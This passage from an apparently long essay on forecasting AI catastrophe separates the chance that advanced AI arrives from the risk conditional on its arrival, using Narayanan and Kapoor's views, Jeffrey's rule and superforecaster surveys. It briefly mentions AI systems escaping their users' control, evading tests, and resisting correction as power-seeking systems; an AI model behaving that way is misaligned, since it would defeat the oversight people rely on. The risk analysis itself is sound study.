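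LeCun's reassurance also depends on his being right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. If one did, the safety argument for his design wouldn't apply to it, because language models don't choose their actions by minimizing a fixed cost of this kind.

Iris, an invented forecaster, shows how this could affect an estimate. She thinks that if advanced AI arrives, there is a 95% chance that it will follow LeCun's design and a 5% chance that it will be a language model. She puts the risk at 0.1% in the first case and 20% in the second. Her conditional risk is then

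95% × 0.1% + 5% × 20% ≈ 1.1%

She looks like Ben. But if advanced AI turns out to be a language model, she will put the risk at 20%, even though she never doubted that advanced AI would come. LeCun hasn't endorsed these numbers, and he might think other safeguards would work on language models. Still, someone who now expects language models to reach human level shouldn't simply adopt his confidence about safety.

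### Slow spread and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to classify. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) but chose not to give probabilities. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, with very large effects that arrive over decades while people stay in control.

To apply the question about tomorrow, we need a definition they accept. They helped to write one in November 2025 with authors of *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world much sooner. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. The table applies that definition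 to four of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments:

| Argument | If strong AGI existed tomorrow | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly | It would help if people still adopted AI slowly | T or R, depending on the definition |
| AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI | It would probably be false | T |
| People can limit what AI is able to do | It would help, but perhaps much less | Partly T, partly R |
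| Markets and regulators punish unsafe companies | It would still help | R |

Narayanan and Kapoor cite historical evidence for slow spread. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect even slower adoption in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous. They mention a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

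They say this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they think the risks come mainly from using AI rather than from developing it. So it is an argument about R under any definition based on what a laboratory can build. It is less reassuring about a system that causes harm before many people use it. They acknowledge that an AI might escape from an obscure company and copy itself, but treat that as a separate problem. Slow adoption could also only delay a catastrophe, as in Hugo's case.

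The second argument is that people who use AI will keep up with AI working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A system that met the definition of strong AGI could perhaps fail to beat people at those two tasks, if chance limits how well anyone can forecast. But a system that did virtually everything faster and more cheaply than top humans would leave little for people to add.

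Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control partly depends on that argument. They propose auditing AI systems, monitoring them, restricting their access, and using circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong. These measures could help even if strong AGI arrived tomorrow, so they seem to lower R. But Narayanan and Kapoor call control "much more tractable" on the assumption that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If strong AGI made that assumption false, they would lose part of their reason for a low R as well as their reason for a low T.

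The fourth argument would hold up better. They think regulators can stop companies from competing by cutting corners, and their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and successful, while Cruise lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so this argument doesn't cover an arms race between countries.

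### What they say would follow from strong AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* authors that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. They said that in such a world their own view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Their statement is unusually direct evidence about how much of their reassurance depends on timelines.

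But they didn't say that such a world would probably end in catastrophe. It might be abnormal because AI had cured most diseases or taken most people's jobs. We can infer from their statement that many of their reasons for a low R would no longer apply, but not whether they would then put the risk at 1% or 50%.

In the joint text, both sides agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI act as people intend, and that AI systems will probably keep behaving in unintended ways that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help contain the harm. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The two sides would still disagree about this even if they accepted the same arrival date.

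The two sides also disagree strongly about timelines. AI Futures Project says in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether AI will start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, but they have also said that it would still be necessary to focus on how people deploy it.

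Narayanan might change his mind over something much less dramatic. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. It is unclear from the comment whether he would raise only T or also R.

An earlier statement also suggests that T matters a lot to them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number, but the question only required AI to do well in graduate exams, which they thought was weak evidence of how well it could do real work. They wrote that they would have supported making a safe transition to AGI a global priority if they had believed the forecast meant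 a 96% chance of AGI in a meaningful sense.

Doubt about timelines therefore seems to explain much of their lack of concern about strong AGI in the next decade. Their case about AI that improves and spreads gradually rests more on human control, which is a reason for a low R.

### The case against using these probabilities

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why they don't want governments to rely on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by using past cases, a well-tested theory, or personal judgment. Car insurers have past cases, and scientists estimating asteroid risk can use thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Nobody has past cases or a well-tested theory for human extinction from AI, so forecasters have to use personal judgment.

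A good track record is little evidence that a forecaster can judge the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two differ only on events with a true probability under 1%, and even there their scores differ only slightly. If each forecasts a separate set of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, another common way of grading forecasts, it would take about a trillion.

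Those figures are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability under 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, and someone could conceivably collect that many. But a good record on a thousand questions about rare floods and bankruptcies would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI extinction, so the lack of similar past cases seems the more serious problem.

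They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could be extremely powerful may be more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer a higher number.

They conclude that a government that restricts who can release AI models should be able to justify the restrictions to people who disagree, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as academic work, or to companies using the results.

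One reader questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it well. They had argued in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That may be a good political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a better defense of forecasts of T than of R. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting AI milestones and economic effects is useful. They found that participants in the 2022 tournament lacked quantitative models, especially for judging how likely bad outcomes were if powerful AI existed. Their objection is therefore mostly to forecasts of R.

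R would be just as hard to estimate if advanced AI existed tomorrow, so their objection about reliability gives no reason to lower either factor. Their suspicion that forecasters are biased upward gives some reason to lower an estimate, but the general lack of evidence makes a 1% conditional risk as hard to justify as a 20% one.

### When a skeptic rejects the split

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably object that dividing their view into T and R misrepresents it. They think of AGI as a property of an AI system together with its surroundings. In their view, AI would have to learn from years of real-world use to become strong AGI, so nobody will build it in a laboratory and then release it. People would be learning to control AI during the same years. If so, there is no point when advanced AI has arrived but the danger is still to come.

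They also decline to predict what will come after the world they describe. They compare our position to that of people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. An estimate of R after strong AGI would be the kind of prediction they think nobody can make well.

But people can say what they would expect from an event they think is very unlikely. An engineer who is sure that a dam will hold can still work out which towns would flood if it broke. Narayanan and Kapoor answered a question of this kind when they agreed that strong AGI within a decade wouldn't be normal. If a sceptic refuses to answer, R is unknown, and nobody should cite that sceptic as someone who thinks advanced AI would be safe.

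The question about tomorrow is flawed because it removes the years of adaptation that many skeptics count on. It would be fairer to also ask each skeptic how dangerous strong AGI would be if it arrived after 40 years of gradual improvement and use. Narayanan and Kapoor think their approach could remain helpful on that slower path. Someone could consistently put the risk at 2% in that case and 30% if strong AGI arrived tomorrow. The 2% would be the wrong number to use for an arrival in the next few years.

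## What a higher probability of advanced AI should do to the risk estimate

Clara gave advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the conditional risk at 6%, for an overall estimate of 1.2%. If she has followed AI closely since then and now gives it an 80% chance, her overall estimate rises to 4.8%, provided she still puts the conditional risk at 6%. But she chose the 6% when she was only supposing that advanced AI would arrive, and the evidence that has since convinced her it probably will may also have changed her view of how dangerous it would be.

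### Two ways of supposing

People can suppose the same thing in two ways and reach different conclusions. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) illustrates this with the assassination of President Kennedy. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, because we still know that somebody shot him. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. We treat the first supposition like a surprising fact we have just learned, but for the second we imagine that a small miracle changed one event and work out what would have happened next.

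"Suppose strong AGI existed tomorrow" is ambiguous in the same way. A skeptic may imagine AGI appearing by miracle in a world that otherwise works as she thinks it does, where intelligence is hard to build and software does what people tell it to. Or she may imagine finding out that AGI is about to arrive, which would mean she was wrong about something and should ask what else she got wrong. R, the conditional risk in the formula, is the risk in the second case, so it has to reflect whatever she would learn from AGI's arrival.

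### Jeffrey's rule

Clara has become more confident that advanced AI will arrive, but she isn't certain. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defends a rule for such changes and illustrates it with a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think the two about equally likely. Then you hear the voice and become 90% sure it is Gielgud, although you couldn't say exactly which features of the voice convinced you.

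Hearing the voice also changes your estimate of whether the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose you put that at 90% if he is Olivier and 10% if he is Gielgud (the percentages are invented). Your estimate was 50% before you heard the voice. It is now 10% × 90% + 90% × 10% = 18%, because you think the reader is probably Gielgud.

The same rule applied to AI gives

P(new) = T(new) × R + (1 − T(new)) × L

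where L is the leftover risk, the chance of an AI catastrophe if advanced AI doesn't arrive. Take the forecaster who gave advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving, with a conditional risk of 5.5% and a leftover risk of 0.5%. Her overall estimate was 1%. If she raises the chance of arrival to 60%, her new estimate is 3.3% + 0.2% = 3.5%. Multiplying her old 1% by six would give 6%, which is too high. Much of the 1% came from weaker AI in futures without advanced AI, and those futures have become less likely.

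Jeffrey's rule suits AI forecasting because people who change their minds about timelines often can't reduce their evidence to a single fact. Someone may spend a week working with a new model and become much more confident that advanced AI is coming, without being able to say which of its answers persuaded her.

### Rigidity

The rule uses the old values of R and L, so it works only if the evidence changes neither. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner says you have to judge that you have learned nothing that would change your earlier conditional probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) limits the rule to experiences whose "sole immediate effect" is to change the probability of one proposition, here that advanced AI will arrive.

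Rigidity seems safe to assume for the recording, since the sound of the voice bears on Leigh only by showing who is reading. But suppose the reader had begun by dedicating the recording to her. You would then have to raise the chance that he loved her even if he was Gielgud, and you could no longer use the old 10%. Jeffrey called the rule "unjustifiable" where rigidity fails. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) adds that rigidity can fail because a change in one belief gives grounds for changing a conditional belief too. It treats these rules as tools for good judgment rather than as valid rules of inference.

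Much of the evidence about AI is like the dedication. When a company releases a model that can work alone for hours, people learn that advanced AI may be close. They also learn whether the model follows instructions, how careful the company was, and how the government reacted, all of which bear on R. Even a benchmark score alone can break rigidity if a forecaster thinks early arrival is more dangerous than late.

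### When the date changes the risk

Julia, another invented forecaster, is sure that advanced AI will arrive eventually, but she thinks it would be more dangerous if it came soon:

| Arrival | Probability | Risk of catastrophe if so | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 2030s | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2040–2070 | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| After 2070 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.8% |

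Her overall estimate is 2.8%. Given arrival by 2070, it is 2.2% ÷ 40% = 5.5%, and given arrival in the 2030s, it is 10%. She could honestly give any of these figures when asked how dangerous advanced AI would be. Learning that advanced AI will arrive at some point wouldn't change her estimate, because she already believed it. Learning that it will arrive in the 2030s would multiply her estimate by about 3.6.

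Suppose that after a year of rapid progress she changes the three probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%, which raises her chance of arrival by 2070 from 40% to 90%. If she applies Jeffrey's rule with her old 5.5%, she gets 90% × 5.5% + 10% × 1%, or about 5.1%. If she recalculates each row of the table, she gets 5% + 1.6% + 0.1% = 6.7%. The first result is too low because it uses her old risk given arrival by 2070. That risk is now 7.3%, since most of the added probability went to the 2030s.

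Jeffrey's rule still works for Julia if she applies it to three periods instead of two, because her evidence moved probability between the periods without changing the risk within any of them. When the rigidity condition fails, a finer division can often restore it. Jeffrey pointed out that the finest possible division always satisfies the condition, but that using it amounts to starting from scratch. Forecasters therefore need a few categories that separate more dangerous arrivals of advanced AI from less dangerous ones, much as LEAP did by asking about slow and rapid progress.

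### When arrival proves a forecaster wrong

Kofi is torn between two views of AI, though he strongly favors one of them:

| View | Kofi's confidence in it | Chance of arrival | Risk if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is hard to build and harmless | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Advanced AI is near and dangerous | 10% | 90% | 30% |

If he assumes that advanced AI arrives, he should put the risk at 15.5%. Arrival is nine times as likely on the other view as on the one he believes, so learning that advanced AI was coming would make the two views equally likely to him. His estimate should then be halfway between their figures of 1% and 30%. If someone asks him for this conditional estimate, he may well say 1%, because that is the figure on the view he believes.

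The formula gives the same answer. His overall chance of arrival is 90% × 10% + 10% × 90% = 18%. His overall risk is 90% × 10% × 1% + 10% × 90% × 30%, or about 2.8%, and 2.8% divided by 18% is 15.5%. If he insisted on a conditional risk of 1%, his overall risk would be only 0.18%, about a fifteenth of what his own views imply.

Kofi could also average 1% and 30% using his present confidence in the two views, which gives 3.9%. This is his answer to the miracle version of the question. If advanced AI appeared by miracle, that would be no evidence that it had been easy to build, so he would stay 90% confident that it was harmless. Eva and colleagues describe a rule that works this way, called imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed. It moves the probability of each possible world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. If AI is hard to build and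 harmless in one world, it is presumably still harmless in the most similar world that has advanced AI.

Kofi's estimate also changes before advanced AI arrives, and by more than Jeffrey's rule predicts. Suppose he sees a run of impressive systems that were nine times as likely on the near-and-dangerous view as on the other. He now thinks the two views are equally likely, so his chance of arrival rises from 18% to 50%. Multiplying 50% by his old conditional risk of 15.5% gives about 7.8%. But his conditional risk has also risen, to 27%, because if advanced AI arrives, he will be 90% sure that the dangerous view was right. His overall estimate should therefore be nearly 14%.

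Real forecasters may resemble Kofi. Among the 33 people who gave numbers for Carlsmith's premises, those with low timeline factors also tended to have low conditional risks. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants in the adversarial collaboration often disagreed because of broader assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Someone who is 90% confident that the world changes slowly has a reason to give low figures for both T and R, and rapid AI progress should weaken that reason for both.

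The link can also run the other way. Someone might think that advanced AI will either be hard to build and dangerous, because it would need a strange new design, or arrive soon and be harmless, because it would grow out of today's fairly obedient models. Giving the two views equal weight and using Kofi's percentages, she would put the risk at 15.5% if advanced AI appeared by miracle, but at 3.9% if she learned that it was coming.

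### How well people suppose

Even a forecaster with consistent views may fail to imagine what she would believe after advanced AI arrived. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people assign the same probability to an event when they suppose a fact as when they learn it. In one experiment, Princeton undergraduates judged whether Bill Clinton had won swing states in the 1992 presidential election. The experimenter showed one group his actual result in another state and asked a second group only to suppose that result. A third group heard nothing about any other state.

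The average probability was 51% among people given no second state, 53% among those who supposed a result in another state, and 64% among those who saw the real result. Those who saw the result were also more accurate, while those who supposed it did no better than someone who always answered 50%. In two experiments with decks of cards, supposing and learning led to similar averages, but the students who supposed were again less accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may lack the imagination to work out what they would believe, and ask whether you could predict your other beliefs if lions turned up in your neighborhood.

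If forecasters have the same problem, surveys that tell them to assume AGI may understate how worried they would be once it was coming. The evidence is thin, because each group had only 20 students and a question about Tennessee in 1992 is very different from one about extinction. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when told to assume AGI, so they clearly did respond to the supposition. But in 2022 they had to imagine most of the details of a world close to AGI, some of which they can observe in 2026.

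### What would make the conditional risk fall

As advanced AI gets closer, the systems people build may turn out to be easy to correct. A forecaster should then lower her estimate of conditional risk, perhaps by enough to cancel the effect of earlier timelines. Clara's chance of arrival has quadrupled, so her overall estimate stays at 1.2% only if her conditional risk falls to a quarter of its old value, from 6% to 1.5%. If it only halves, her overall estimate doubles to 2.4%. Ben already gave advanced AI a 95% chance, which leaves little room for an increase, so almost any reassuring evidence lowers his overall estimate.

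A forecaster shouldn't lower R just because she expects people to learn how to control AI before it arrives. If she expected that all along, her old estimate should already have included it. Her present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a skeptic estimates the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning sign. Her estimate would rise to 3.37% if the sign appeared and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, which gives a weighted average of 1%. The sign's absence is therefore evidence too, and here it should cut the skeptic's estimate by more than half.

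The best recent evidence for a lower R is about how people respond to dangerous models. In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP panelists who expected early government restrictions took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected restrictions to come later argued that restraint by companies replaces government action. Both readings seem partly right, and they have opposite effects on R. One company's restraint is also weak evidence of how the least careful company will behave, which may matter more.

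Governments have also started to act. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which showed that a government will step in quickly when a model worries it. But the order restricted who could use the models, and a dangerous AI system could still escape the control of its permitted users. The median LEAP expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. The same panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the experts mostly expect governments to have some practice at restricting models before AGI arrives.

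The panelists also expect smaller disasters to come early. The median expert gave such a disaster a 62% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance that, if it happens, it happens by 2035. Multiplying these gives about a 31% chance by 2035. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers hoped that early failures would lead people to fix the problem, and on these estimates there is a fair chance of one before AGI. But what people learn would depend on the cause. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and repairing infrastructure software wouldn't teach people much about how to stop a power-seeking AI.

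### What would make it rise

Speed is the most obvious reason for R to rise. If advanced AI arrives in 2032 instead of 2060, researchers and governments have 28 fewer years to learn to control it. Anyone who justified a low R by expecting decades of gradual adaptation has to raise it when her timeline shortens, even if she has learned nothing new about AI systems. Recent evidence, including the Mythos preview's results on long software tasks, points toward shorter timelines.

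Recent cybercrime figures give some support to the view that attackers will benefit from AI before defenders do. The FBI reported losses of nearly $21 billion for 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Panelists with high forecasts argued that AI favors attackers because old computer systems and human habits will remain easy to exploit. Their argument weakens the hope that people will be safe because they will have AI too. But the FBI's totals don't show how much of the increase AI caused, and most estimates of R are about loss of control, which is very different from fraud.

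Rapid progress could also damage the institutions that are supposed to respond. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, but expected little change without that assumption. Panelists who expected more backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. This is only a forecast, but it bears on existential catastrophe in a way that death tolls don't, because a government with such tools might be impossible to remove.

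The reassuring evidence is mostly about how people react to models they can still control, and little of it addresses the central question of whether people can correct a highly capable system that resists correction. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that making AI act as people intend is an unsolved problem. The evidence could justify a modest cut in R for someone who had expected companies and governments to do nothing. It doesn't seem strong enough to justify the fourfold cut Clara would need to keep her overall estimate unchanged, especially since the shorter timeline is itself a reason to raise R.

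### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

If superforecasters' low estimates of AI catastrophe in 2022 came mainly from doubt about timelines, those estimates should have risen a great deal by now. In 2022, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. The 2026 answers from LEAP's superforecasters imply about 40% by 2047. They gave no figure for 2070, but the experts' similar answers suggest around 60%.

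Jeffrey's rule shows how the estimate of extinction risk should have changed if only timelines had changed. In 2022 the superforecasters' median estimates were 0.225% overall and 1% assuming AGI by 2070, which implies a risk of about 0.11% if AGI didn't arrive by then. With a 60% chance of AGI by 2070, the new estimate is 60% × 1% + 40% × 0.11%, or about 0.64%, which is nearly three times the old figure but still below 1%. If their estimate for a global catastrophe rose in the same proportion, it would go from 2.13% to about 6%.

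Nobody can check that prediction yet, because the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 summary gives only the experts' medians for a global catastrophe. The experts' median fell instead, from 12% in the tournament to 10% in LEAP, even though the LEAP estimate was conditional on rapid progress.

The change of panel probably explains much of that fall. The tournament had only a few dozen AI experts, while Murphy and colleagues drew LEAP's 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. LEAP's definition of AGI also leaves out physical work, so a superforecaster whose views hadn't changed since 2022 could reasonably have given AGI a higher probability in 2026.

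Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. Most individuals' ratings changed by no more than one level. The superforecasters now expect about as much impact from AI as the experts do, and their timelines are if anything slightly earlier.

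The superforecasters don't seem to have become gloomier. About 70% of them expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts. Someone could expect that and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, so we can't infer their conditional risk from this. But it would be surprising if many of them had privately thought like Ada in 2022 and had now become as worried as she would be.

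Good Judgment's superforecasters provide a small test of rigidity. Their overall estimate rose from 0.3% in September 2022 to 1% in May 2023. If their conditional risk had stayed fixed, the rise in their timeline factor would have taken the estimate only to about 0.36%. The change in the group's membership may account for some of the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that R will stay fixed as T rises.

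### Acting on a conditional risk of 1 to 3%

Several of the low estimates lead to a conditional risk in this range. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, and Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's answers to Carlsmith imply 1.3% and 2% for an existential catastrophe. With a little over 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance about 240 million. These figures exclude people who would otherwise have been born later.

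Some of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration found such numbers alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The skeptics' median forecast was 1% for that outcome, but only 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

For easy precautions, such as testing models before release, the second skeptic is probably right. The difference between 1% and 25% matters more when a precaution means giving up a lot. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. The delay would save about 16 million lives in expectation if the conditional risk is 2%, and about 200 million if it is 25%. If getting AI a year earlier would save 50 million lives through new medicines, then for someone who counts only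 people alive today, the delay would be a mistake at 2% but well worth it at 25%.

"Low" estimates of conditional risk also vary enormously. Thorstad's answers imply a risk of about 0.00003%, or roughly 2,400 expected deaths if the catastrophe were extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who accepts the 0.00003% figure may both call themselves skeptics, but the first has over 30,000 times as much reason to pay to reduce the risk.

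Whether to act on the overall estimate or the conditional risk depends on when the decision takes effect. Someone choosing between AI safety and pandemic preparedness for this year's grants should use the overall estimate, because money spent on AI safety may be wasted if advanced AI never comes. A company deciding whether to release an advanced system should use the conditional risk, because by then the system exists. Governments preparing for that decision, for example by agreeing in advance on what would make them stop a release, should also use the conditional risk.

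Whether Kofi should use 15.5% or 3.9% depends on what he is deciding. If he learns that advanced AI is coming and wants to know how much to prepare, he should use 15.5%. If he is a minister deciding whether to fund a huge project that would produce it, he should use a figure closer to 3.9%, because AI's arrival would be partly the result of his spending and so weaker evidence that it had been easy to build all along. Philosophers disagree about cases like this. As Eva and colleagues explain, one school of decision theory evaluates a choice by supposing that you have learned you will make it, and the other by supposing that you make it happen.

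Earlier arrival can matter even to someone like Ben, whose estimate hardly changes. A 1% risk he expected in the 2080s may now fall in the 2030s, which leaves less time to reduce it. He also has little to gain from further forecasts of arrival, whereas learning that the conditional risk was really 0.1% or 10% would lower or raise his estimate about tenfold.
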